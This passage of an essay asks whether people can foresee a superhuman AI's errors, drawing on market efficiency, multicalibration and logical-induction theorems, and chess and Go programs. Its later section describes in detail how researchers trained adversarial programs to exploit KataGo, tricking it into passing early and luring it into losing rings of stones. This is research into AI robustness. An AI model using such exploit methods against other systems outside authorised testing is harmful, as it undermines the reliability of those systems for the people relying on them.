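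Shiller acknowledged that no evidence could refute efficiency if the fair return can vary without limit, because some series of fair returns will fit any prices. He therefore calculated how much the fair return would have to vary to explain the S&P data. Its normal range, after inflation, would have had to be about −4% to 13.5%, which he thought was too wide to be plausible. Others accept large changes in the reward for risk, and the disagreement continues.

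Two assets that make identical payments should have the same price under any model of risk, so if their prices differ, at least one is wrong. The Academy cites a 1999 study by Froot and Dabora that documented such differences between the prices of Royal Dutch Shell shares in the American and Dutch markets. Obstacles to trading limited anyone's ability to profit from them.

### What happens when researchers publish a pattern

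McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, found another way to separate errors from pay for risk. They collected 97 characteristics that published studies had used to predict which shares would outperform. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and betting against the fifth with the worst. They then compared these returns during the period covered by the original study, between the end of its data and its publication, and after publication.

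If a pattern was a statistical accident, it should vanish as soon as the original data end. If it was fair pay for risk, it should survive publication, because reading about it gives investors no reason to accept the risk for less. If it was a pricing error, it should shrink after publication as traders learn to exploit it.

The predictors' average return was 0.582% a month in the original data, 0.402% between the end of that data and publication, and 0.264% after publication. After allowing for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimated that returns were 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication. They attribute at most 26 percentage points of the decline to statistical accident, since some traders probably knew of the findings early, and at least the remaining 32 to publication. Returns also fell less among shares that are costly or risky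 to trade.

The results suggest that many of the patterns were partly real errors that shrank once more people knew about them. They also show how much an error's predictability depends on the observer. Someone who discovered a pattern ten years before publication could foresee errors that were much harder to profit from later. The remaining returns might compensate investors for risk, or they might come from errors that cost too much to remove.

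### Why some errors must remain

Even in a well-functioning market, prices can't contain all the information that is costly to gather. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that if prices did contain all of it, nobody could earn anything by gathering it. Traders would stop paying for research, prices would lose the information, and research would become profitable again. A market can therefore sustain only what Grossman and Stiglitz call an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices contain some of this information but not all of it.

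In their model, the return on a risky asset is θ + ε. A trader can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay see only the price. The price tells them something about θ, because informed traders buy more when θ is high, but it also moves when the supply of the asset changes at random. As more traders pay, the price reveals more and the advantage of being informed shrinks. Traders stop joining the informed group when the advantage just covers the cost. At that point,

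1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. The left side is the share of the information that the price does not reveal. If ac = 0.05 and n = 1, this share is about 10.5%. Halving the cost of information reduces it to about 5.1%.

The formula applies when some traders pay for information and others don't, and Grossman and Stiglitz proved it only for this example. More generally, foreseeable errors remain in such a market, and they are just large enough to repay traders for the cost of finding them.

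### What carries over to a single mind

Markets show that estimates can be badly wrong even when almost no one can say in which direction. This is a reason to doubt that clever people could spot a superintelligence's mistakes. Finding errors takes resources for a superintelligence, as it does for investors, so the machine might reasonably stop improving an estimate when a better answer isn't worth the computing power.

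The way markets correct errors doesn't carry over to a single agent. One well-funded trader who notices a wrong share price can correct it without persuading anybody. A single agent must find its own errors, and no rival profits by fixing the ones it misses. In this respect it is more like the Bank of Japan's governing board than like a market. A superintelligence could do better than such a committee only through its own ability and motivation. Markets are therefore good evidence that errors can be unforeseeable to almost everyone, but poor evidence that intelligence alone will make them so.

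Someone who discovers something about Nintendo can buy or sell its shares, and the trade moves the price to reflect a little of what they know. A person who knows something that an AI doesn't must find some way to tell it. There is also no financial reward for noticing that an AI has misjudged the amount of hydrogen in a star. Most professional investors fail to beat the market, and this is evidence that pricing errors are hard to predict because so many people have been paid to look for them. An absence of successful critics of an AI might only mean that few people had looked for its errors.

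In other ways, a single mind has an easier task than a market. Traders who believe a price is wrong may run out of money before it changes, but a machine can revise its estimate without borrowing money. Its errors can also be easier to measure, since checking an estimate of the amount of hydrogen in a star doesn't require a model of fair returns, as judging a market price does.

A version of the joint-hypothesis problem returns, however, if the machine's announcements serve a goal other than accuracy. An observer who doesn't know what a hospital's machine minimizes can't tell whether its high estimates of the beds needed reflect a bias or an allowance for the harm a shortage would do.

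Markets are best at forecasting their own prices over the next few weeks, where traders get rapid feedback. Their record on the value of shares over many years is much more doubtful. The comparison with markets therefore gives more reason to expect an AI to be efficient on questions it can check quickly and often than on questions like the effects of a policy over 20 years.

### Would competing AI systems come closer?

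Several AI systems that bet against one another would provide some of the correction that a single system lacks. If one system's estimates were too high, another could profit by betting that they would turn out lower, and the market's combined estimate would fall. AI could also make analysis cheaper, which in Grossman and Stiglitz's model makes prices more informative. But the resulting efficiency would be in the market price, so a person who consulted only one of the systems wouldn't benefit from it.

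The systems would also have to be real rivals. If ten of them learned the same mistake from the same data, none would bet against it. Arbital counts perfect cooperation between copies of one AI as an advantage over companies, but such copies would give the market almost no independent checking. Grossman and Stiglitz also expect trading to become thin when nearly everyone has the same information, so someone might have to subsidize the betting. The bets would also need outcomes that people could observe within a reasonable time, which rules out many of the questions people would most like an AI to judge.

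Separate machines may not be necessary, since a mathematical method called logical induction puts an imagined market of competing traders inside a single reasoner.

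## Mathematical results on when a weaker observer can predict a stronger predictor's errors

The arguments so far have been vague about which rules an observer can use to predict a machine's residuals. Computer scientists have proved theorems that specify these rules, including for observers much weaker than the machine.

### Efficiency relative to a class of auditors

Suppose a machine forecasts events that either happen or don't. For each case, it receives some facts, x, and gives a probability, A. As before, the outcome Y is 1 or 0, and the residual R is Y − A. An auditor is a person or program that looks for a pattern in the residuals. Mathematically, an auditor is a function c that takes x and A and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the auditor expects the forecast to be too low, and a negative number means too high.

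The machine is multicalibrated with respect to a class of auditors if, for every auditor c in the class,

|E[c(x, A) · R]| ≤ γ,

where γ is a small tolerance. If an auditor's numbers tend to have the same sign as the residuals, the average on the left is large, and the auditor has foreseen the direction of some of the errors. An auditor can also test a single group by returning 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. An auditor that looks only at the forecast tests ordinary calibration.

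Multicalibration can be interpreted as a precise form of epistemic efficiency relative to the chosen auditors, although the papers on it don't discuss superintelligence. The efficiency condition E[R | I] = 0 holds exactly when E[c · R] = 0 for every bounded function c of what the observer knows. Multicalibration requires this equality only for functions in a chosen class, and only to within the tolerance γ. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2018 as a fairness standard, so that forecasts would be calibrated within many groups of people as well as in the whole population.

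The tolerance makes the condition weak for small groups, because a group's contribution to the average is its share of the cases times its average residual. If γ is 0.01, the average residual can be at most 0.05 for a group that makes up 20% of cases, but it can be 1, the largest possible, for a group that makes up 1%. A machine could therefore be multicalibrated and still make large, foreseeable errors in rare cases.

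### A calibrated machine with foreseeable errors

Suppose a machine gives each of 1,000 hospital patients a 70% chance of going home within a week, and 700 of them do, so the forecasts are calibrated. But only half of the 200 patients who live alone go home within the week.

| Patients | Went home | Average residual | Brier score | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 who live alone | 50% | −0.20 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
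| 800 others | 75% | +0.05 | 0.19 | 0.1875 |
| All 1,000 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

A nurse who knows this pattern can predict that the forecasts will be too high for patients who live alone and slightly too low for the others. Changing the forecasts to 50% for patients who live alone and 75% for the others lowers the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.20. The nurse could be much worse than the machine at every other kind of forecast and still make this improvement.

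An auditor that returns 1 for patients who live alone and 0 for the others gets an average of 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.04. An auditor that returns −1 for patients who live alone and 1 for the others gets 0.08, which is the most any auditor can get from knowing who lives alone. If the class includes this second auditor, the machine isn't multicalibrated for any tolerance below 0.08.

### Correcting one error after another

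Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also showed how to repair such a machine. If an auditor c finds that E[c · R] = β, add βc to every forecast, and cut off any result that falls below 0 or above 1. Before the cutting, which can only help, the new average squared error is

E[(R − βc)²] = E[R²] − 2β² + β²E[c²] ≤ E[R²] − β².

The last step holds because c² is never more than 1. So each repair lowers the Brier score by at least β².

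In the hospital example, the second auditor's β is 0.08. The repair lowers the forecast to 62% for patients who live alone and raises it to 78% for the others, which reduces the Brier score by 0.0064. The forecast for the others is now too high, since only 75% of them go home.

A machine can't keep correcting errors for one auditor and exposing new ones to another forever. Every repair of a violation larger than γ lowers the Brier score by more than γ², and the score starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below 0. The machine therefore needs fewer than 1/γ² repairs, however many auditors the class contains. For a tolerance of 0.05, that is fewer than 400. The procedure requires a record of outcomes and some way of finding an auditor that has spotted an error.

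Once the repairs are finished, the auditors' rules are of little use, even to people who care about some mistakes more than others. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) give the example of deciding what a person who may have an infectious disease can do. Letting an infected person go for a walk does less harm than letting them work in a nursing home, so the two decisions call for different levels of caution. Gopalan and colleagues proved that each decision-maker can take the same multicalibrated forecast, adjust it for their own losses by a simple formula, and do nearly as well as with the best rule in the class, provided the losses are convex and don't change too abruptly. The result fails for some slightly more complicated rules. For example, a machine that is multicalibrated with respect to a set of scores may do worse than a rule that acts when one of those scores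 passes a threshold.

### When aiming for accuracy is enough

A designer can make these repairs deliberately, but Arbital's argument is about a machine optimized only for accuracy. Such a machine doesn't always become multicalibrated, as the example of the machine that could fit only straight lines shows. The most accurate model in the family used for logistic regression may not even be calibrated. This problem doesn't arise when the family of models includes the perfect forecaster, but real families rarely do.

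Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, found a more useful case between these extremes. The auditors are all the neural networks with k nodes, the units that each perform a small calculation. The machine is a network with n nodes whose average squared error is within ε of the lowest that any n-node network can reach. Błasiok and colleagues proved that for any α > 0, and for all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every such machine is multicalibrated with tolerance √(α + ε).

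For example, if the auditors have 998 nodes, α is 0.0025 and ε is negligible, then the tolerance is 0.05. This is strict enough to rule out the hospital machine's error if a network of 998 nodes can recognize patients who live alone. The theorem allows up to 400,000 exceptional sizes, which is only 1% of the sizes up to 40 million nodes.

The proof turns Arbital's argument into mathematics. Suppose an auditor with k nodes finds a violation β in a machine with n nodes. A network with n + k + 2 nodes can contain the machine, the auditor and the repair, with the two extra nodes doing the cutting off at 0 and 1. Its average squared error is lower than the machine's by at least β². Write L(n) for the lowest error that a network of n nodes can reach. Since the machine's error is at most L(n) + ε,

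β² ≤ L(n) − L(n + k + 2) + ε.

If adding k + 2 nodes would lower the best possible error by no more than α, then β is at most √(α + ε). The exceptional sizes are those where the extra nodes would lower the error by more than α. Since the error lies between 0 and 1, it can fall by more than α at most 1/α times as the network grows in steps of k + 2 nodes. There are k + 2 possible starting sizes for this sequence of steps, so there are at most (k + 2)/α exceptional sizes.

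This works even if the machine is inaccurate, provided that slightly larger networks are hardly better. The auditor has difficulty foreseeing the machine's errors because adding the auditor to the network would improve it little. A larger network's errors are therefore not automatically less foreseeable than a smaller one's.

A designer can avoid the exceptional sizes by adding a penalty of α/(k + 2) for each node and choosing the network with the lowest sum of error and penalties. Adding an auditor to that network would raise the penalties by α, so it can't reduce the error by more than α. Otherwise, the larger network would have had a lower total. Foreseeable errors therefore remain only where the penalty for removing them would exceed the gain, much as in Grossman and Stiglitz's market.

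### A voter who corrects a better-informed machine

Błasiok and colleagues couldn't show that exceptional sizes are as common among neural networks as their bound allows, but they proved that such sizes exist in a simpler setting. Suppose 101 people each vote yes or no at random, with equal probability, and a machine forecasts whether yes will win. The machine can read only a fixed set of 92 votes. An auditor reads the other nine and returns 1 if most are yes and −1 if most are no.

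The machine can pick the winner about 90% of the time, while an auditor who reads only nine votes can do so about 60% of the time. The auditor can still predict the machine's errors, because the nine votes help decide the outcome but are unrelated to the 92 votes behind the machine's forecast. For m votes and an auditor who reads k of them, the general formula gives a violation of more than (1/π)√(k/m), which here is about 0.095. The same is true of any machine that reads 92 votes or fewer, however it uses them.

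A machine that could read all 101 votes would make no errors. The auditor succeeds because this machine can read at most 92, and the nine it can't read matter to the result.

### What the theorem leaves out

Błasiok and colleagues call their model "highly unrealistic" because it assumes unlimited training data and computing power. The theorem concerns networks with nearly the lowest possible error for their size, which the usual training methods may not find. It also requires the auditor to see the same facts as the machine, and future cases to come from the same distribution as the cases on which the machine was optimized. If hospitals change their rules for discharging patients, a nurse who has heard about the change may foresee errors that the theorem would otherwise exclude.

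A person's rule counts as an auditor only if a network of k nodes could compute it from the machine's inputs, and the theorem does not specify how large k should be for a doctor or an economist. A larger k extends the guarantee to more observers but also raises the number of exceptional sizes. Błasiok and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that fairness "comes for free" when a network minimizes its error, and they knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive data sets.

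### Knowing when a machine will be wrong

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for probability forecasts of yes-or-no events, knowing when to distrust a machine is closely linked to knowing in which direction it errs. By contrast, investors can anticipate large changes in share prices without knowing whether prices will rise or fall.

A probability forecast implies an estimate of its own squared error. If a machine gives an event a 70% chance, the squared error will be 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the 70% is right, the expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. An observer who expects a larger error must think the event is less than 70% likely, and therefore that the forecast is too high.

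The hospital machine's forecasts imply an error of 0.21 for every patient, and that is the correct average. But the nurse can predict an error of 0.29 for patients who live alone and 0.19 for the others. Gollakota and colleagues measure the value of such predictions by their advantage, which is how much they reduce the average squared difference between predicted and actual errors. The nurse's advantage is

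0.2 × 0.08² + 0.8 × 0.02² = 0.0016.

Any observer with an advantage of *a* can be turned into an auditor that finds a multicalibration violation of at least *a*/2. Conversely, an auditor that finds a violation of β can be turned into a predictor of errors with an advantage of at least β², though this result uses a measure of violation that gives less weight to forecasts near 50%.

Squared error has a blind spot at forecasts of exactly 50%, where it is 0.25 whether or not the event happens. If a machine gives a 50% chance to events that happen 90% of the time, an observer can easily predict the direction of its errors but can't improve on its implied estimate of their size. Gollakota and colleagues suggest scoring forecasts in several ways, each with a different blind spot.

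They tested the connection on two public data sets, one on credit defaults and the other on a bank's marketing. They trained several kinds of forecasting model, then trained separate programs to predict the models' errors from the same inputs. These programs had a larger advantage when the model was badly calibrated for at least one of 13 or 15 chosen groups, but almost none over logistic regression, random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) or small neural networks. This suggests that ordinary training can leave little for an observer with the same inputs to find, at least on small tables of data.

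### Facts the machine never saw

An observer can do better if it has information the predictor lacks. Gollakota and colleagues describe a machine trained on X-rays from several hospitals. Even if the machine is multicalibrated with respect to complicated rules about the images, a doctor who has examined the patient or knows the medical history may be able to foresee its errors with a simple rule, because no amount of computing power could extract that information from the image. Researchers have also tested human experts as observers of this kind.

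The missing information can also be inside the machine. Some networks use their internal calculations to produce both a forecast and a prediction of that forecast's error. If the error prediction is more accurate than the error implied by the forecast, those calculations contain a correction that the forecast doesn't include.

### A market inside one reasoner

The machine is uncertain about patients and votes because it lacks information. A reasoner can also be uncertain because it hasn't had time to work something out. Finding a very late digit of π, for example, requires no new observation but could take longer than anyone has. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Nate Soares and two others, all then at MIRI, proposed a standard for reasoners in this position.

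"Logical Induction" describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement each day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a 50% chance, traders can buy or sell its shares for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process proves one theorem after another, which reveals what the shares are worth.

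For example, suppose the reasoner sells shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day, forever. A trader who buys one each day spends a limited amount before the proof appears and gains 50 cents a day afterwards. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits the reasoner if the trader can lose only a limited amount but can gain without limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can compute its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

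Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, the algorithm considers more traders from a list of all the efficient ones. It gives each trader a limited budget and a small weight, and combines their orders into those of a single large trader. It then searches for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true, and uses those prices as the day's probabilities.

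A logical inductor, unlike an ordinary single mind, has built-in traders that would profit from its mistakes, so a single reasoner can in principle resist predictable errors the way a market does.

### What logical induction guarantees in the long run

A logical inductor learns patterns long before it can check them. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes longer and longer to run, the inductor eventually gives a probability near 1, by day n, to the claim that the nth output is one of those values, even if running the program would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of them. If no efficient method can predict certain late digits of π, the inductor learns to give each a 10% chance of being a 7.

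They also proved a result about directional bias. Let Ri be the residual for the ith statement, based on the reasoner's probability on day i. Someone tries to pick out statements for which the residuals will be mostly positive or mostly negative, by giving each a weight wi between 0 and 1. The weights can depend on the prices, but must come from an efficient rule and change only gradually as the prices change. If the weights add up to infinity, and the rule leaves enough time to learn the truth of each chosen statement before the next, then

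(w₁R₁ + … + wₙRₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → 0 as n → ∞.

The weights do the job of an auditor, and the tolerance shrinks to zero.

The timing requirement matters because unforeseeable errors can come in long runs. Suppose a single late digit of π determines whether a billion statements in a row are all true or all false. A reasoner that can't compute the digit should give each statement a 50% chance. If they all turn out true, every residual in the run is +0.5, although nobody could have known this beforehand. If each run is ten times as long as the last, the average residual can swing back and forth forever. Without timely feedback, the theorem guarantees only that the average keeps returning close to zero.

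### Why the guarantee says little about any given day

A trader counts as exploiting the reasoner only if its gains are unlimited, so one that makes a million dollars from the reasoner's mistakes and then runs out of opportunities hasn't exploited it. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so it could give absurd probabilities every day for the first million years and still meet the standard.

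No general method can calculate how long the reasoner needs to become confident in a provable statement. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no computable function gives, for every provable statement, a day after which the reasoner's probability for it will stay above 99%, or above any other level chosen in advance. Such a function would provide a general method for deciding which statements are provable, and logicians have shown that none exists.

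Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't decide which questions are worth thinking about. Logical induction therefore shows that a reasoner can have errors that a huge class of observers can't exploit forever, but it gives no reason to expect that people will be unable to foresee a particular AI's errors in a particular year.

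### Outcomes that depend on the forecast

Some errors are foreseeable however intelligent the forecaster is, because the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose a storm will certainly flood a town unless the town closes its flood barrier, which it does whenever the official forecast gives at least a 50% chance of a flood. A forecast below 50% is too low because the barrier stays open and the town floods, while a forecast of 50% or higher is too high because the closed barrier prevents the flood. The error is always at least 50 percentage points, and anyone who knows the town's rule and sees the forecast can predict its direction.

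The statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid used this kind of rule in 1985 to prove that no forecasting method is calibrated for every possible sequence of events. In the version in *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013), it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%. The paper also proves that every forecasting method is miscalibrated on typical sequences. "Typical" has a technical meaning from topology here and doesn't imply that real weather behaves this way.

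Arbital's argument fails in the flooded town even if the forecaster knows the rule. If the forecaster is about to announce 30%, it can work out that this will be too low. But if it announces 90% instead, the town closes the barrier and the new forecast is too high. The earlier proof assumed that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, but this forecaster has no way to do so.

The forecaster's private beliefs might still be efficient, since it could announce 30% while being certain that the flood will come. But distinguishing beliefs from announcements doesn't help if the outcome depends on the belief itself. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner who asks how likely this claim is to be true: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." If you become confident that the claim is true, you make it false, and if you become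 confident that it is false, you make it true.

This problem doesn't affect Yudkowsky's example, because the amount of hydrogen in a star doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of it. It can affect forecasts of bank failures or elections, since people may act on them. No agent's errors can be unforeseeable on every possible question, including questions about its own forecasts.

### Ways around the impossibility

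One way to avoid the problem is to limit how precisely the observer can see the forecast. Suppose the forecasts alternate between 49% and 51%, and the town floods after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast. An observer who rounds both to 50% sees a flood half the time. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) similarly points out that forecasts that approach 50% equally often from above and below look calibrated when counted together.

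Logical induction relies on the same kind of limit. Its traders must adjust their orders gradually as prices change, so they can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. If each statement in a series is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a logical inductor's prices for them approach 50 cents. The prices get so close that these traders can't tell whether they are above or below 50 cents, though someone who could read them exactly would still foresee every error.

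A forecaster can also choose at random between nearby forecasts. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a 1998 proof by Foster and Rakesh Vohra that random choices can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather does. This works only if the weather can't react to the forecast actually chosen. The original problem returns if the town sees the forecast before deciding about the barrier.

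Foster and Hart explain such methods by a principle they call forecast hedging. The forecaster chooses each forecast so that its error will tend to offset past errors. If past forecasts were too high, the next ones will tend to be too low. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it improves the past record without predicting the weather. They think this makes the good calibration of many public forecasters less surprising. It is another reason not to treat calibration as evidence of knowledge.

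The problem disappears if people react to forecasts gradually. Suppose the town closes more sections of its barrier as the forecast rises, so that the chance of a flood falls steadily from 80% when the forecast is 0% to 20% when the forecast is 100%. For a forecast p, the chance of a flood is 0.8 − 0.6p. The forecaster can solve p = 0.8 − 0.6p and announce 50%, which is then the actual chance of a flood. If the chance of an event changes continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast matches the chance it produces, and an observer who knows how the town reacts can't predict the direction of such a forecast's error.

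## Superhuman game programs and the mistakes people can still find in them

Computers overtook the best human players at chess in the late 1990s and at Go in 2016, so games offer the longest record of whether programs that outperform people still make errors people can foresee. A program's moves test instrumental efficiency, the counterpart of epistemic efficiency for actions. But many programs also estimate their chance of winning, and that estimate, like any other probability forecast, has a residual, the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

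Arbital held that an ordinary player should treat the chess engines of the time as efficient, but that an expert, such as an International Grandmaster with hours to think, might still find a real mistake in an engine's play.

### Chess engines in 2025 and 2026

Chess engines are now so strong that they often beat masters despite starting without a major piece. Larry Kaufman, an American grandmaster, runs versions of the open-source engine Leela that specialize in these handicap games, called odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against opponents ranging from strong club players to an International Master. The opponents had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five.

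Leela does even better when people have little time. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters in the world's top 50, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for beating Leela over a series of blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong won more games than he lost, 20 to 14.

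Kaufman estimates that, with more time, rook odds would make an even match for a typical International Master and knight odds for a strong grandmaster. He values a knight at the start of the game at about three pawns. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the engines' lead over top players lower, at 2.4 pawns, up from less than one pawn when a computer first beat the world champion. So those early engines must have made many mistakes, though few people could have pointed them out.

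Odds games measure the size of an engine's lead, but they don't directly test whether people can foresee its mistakes. A player who starts a rook ahead can win without noticing a single error by Leela. In Jerusalem, everyone who won a rook-odds game played it with an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, so they seem to have won mainly by making few errors.

Odd-looking moves are also harder to judge in these games. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that keeping up the tension matters more in odds chess than finding the best moves, and that the engine must often accept an even worse position, for instance by sacrificing more pawns. Such a move might lose to a perfect opponent but be the best way to beat a person.

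Players have still found one predictable habit in Leela's play. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times. Leela plays as if its opponent were strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a repetition when it is behind. Weaker players take the draw, while stronger ones play on. Kaufman thinks this is why Leela's results in Jerusalem, relative to its opponents' ratings, were better against titled players. Anyone who knows that an opponent is weak can predict that Leela will allow a draw when it should play for a win. Leela makes this mistake because it lacks information about its opponent, so more skill at chess wouldn't fix it.

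Arbital's caution about experts still applies. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024), a study of teams of people and machines, notes that there are collections of peculiar chess problems that are difficult for superhuman programs, although people can reason out the solutions. A person who recognizes such a problem can predict that the program will struggle. The collections show that these positions exist, but are little evidence of how often they come up in games.

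### AlphaGo's loss in game four

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go, and won the first three. AlphaGo maximized its chance of winning regardless of the margin, so it would give up points to make a win safer. Such moves could look weak to someone counting points, and some commentators took move 167 in the second game for a blunder.

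AlphaGo made a real mistake in the fourth game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, then answered Lee's move 78, which commentators called brilliant, with an error. According to NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70% at move 79, and the estimate fell sharply only at move 87. AlphaGo eventually resigned.

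One loss after a 70% estimate is weak evidence of bias, since a player with perfectly calibrated estimates loses three in ten such games. AlphaGo's delay in lowering its estimate is stronger evidence, because for several moves after its error, someone who understood Lee's move could have predicted that the estimate would fall.

Lee found the move at the board without a computer, so a person did find a superhuman program's weakness by thinking. His success was hard to repeat. In the fifth game, a commentator thought AlphaGo had made a similar mistake at move 48, but Hassabis thought the move might have been creative and effective, and AlphaGo won.

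Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, said in June 2016 that the team had fixed the weakness and that AlphaGo would now keep its advantage after move 78. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020) reports that KataGo, a later program, also keeps a comfortable lead from that position.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked systematically for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

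Wang and colleagues trained an attacker program in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker started with a random network and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo instead of imitating it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network on any position but couldn't inspect the network's internal numbers. The attacker first played an early, weak version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it faced stronger versions, and then KataGo was allowed more search.

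The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo won only three, but after its last move in each game it estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The attacker's network predicted the results almost perfectly.

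Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new attacker against the protected version. The new attacker found a different flaw. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it (its liberties). The attacker sacrifices a small group to lure KataGo into surrounding it with a ring of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, but it doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late.

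With 4,096 visits a move, the original KataGo is already far stronger than any person, but the new attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. The attacker won 72% of 50 games when KataGo had 10 million visits a move, which can take over an hour a move on good home hardware. Wang and colleagues then let KataGo search a billion visits in each of five positions where it had its last chance to save the game, and it chose a losing move in all five.

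In games that it lost this way, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. If KataGo forecasts a 99% chance of winning and wins 2.7% of the games, the average residual is about −0.96, close to the worst possible value of −1. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring of stones and counts the same liberties several times, so it rates the ring as very safe.

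The attacker is a poor Go player that ranked at about novice level on a public server and lost to amateurs. It is therefore an example of an observer that is generally far weaker than a predictor but can still cause and foresee the predictor's errors.

### A person repeats the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo that outsiders had set up. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

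Pelrine also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. Without further training, the attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. The general strategy seems to have worked better against new opponents than the attacking program's exact way of playing.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with rings to start 0.08% of KataGo's training games. By May 2023, a new KataGo network using a moderate amount of search had beaten the original attacker in all 400 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, after which it won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

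In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defenses, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first was Wu's method after another year of training. The second was an arms race in which they trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's original design had caused the flaw.

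| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
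| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last attacker used more computing power than its target, a transformer program, because that program had a short training run. In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The other attacks in the table all use rings. Most of these rings look nearly the same to people, who defend against them equally easily, but KataGo had to learn each variation separately.

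The defenses did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games after the arms race won only 4% when its opponent had 4,096 visits. *ResTNet* (2024), which Tseng and colleagues also cite, tested a network that combines the two designs and found it more robust to a set of ring positions than a conventional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### Errors foreseen by reasoning and errors found by search

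The Go results show that even a very large advantage in average strength doesn't make a program efficient in every position. Rings of stones are rare in ordinary games, so a huge error in positions that contain them hardly changes a program's average error. Multicalibration also allows large errors in rare cases. But an attacker can make rings appear in every game.

But nobody predicted the ring attack by thinking about KataGo. Players, including professionals, had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues say they learned of the flaw only after training the attacker. The training required about 2,200 GPU-days and a frozen copy of KataGo to practice against. This supports Arbital's view that people should doubt their ability to spot a much stronger program's mistakes unaided.

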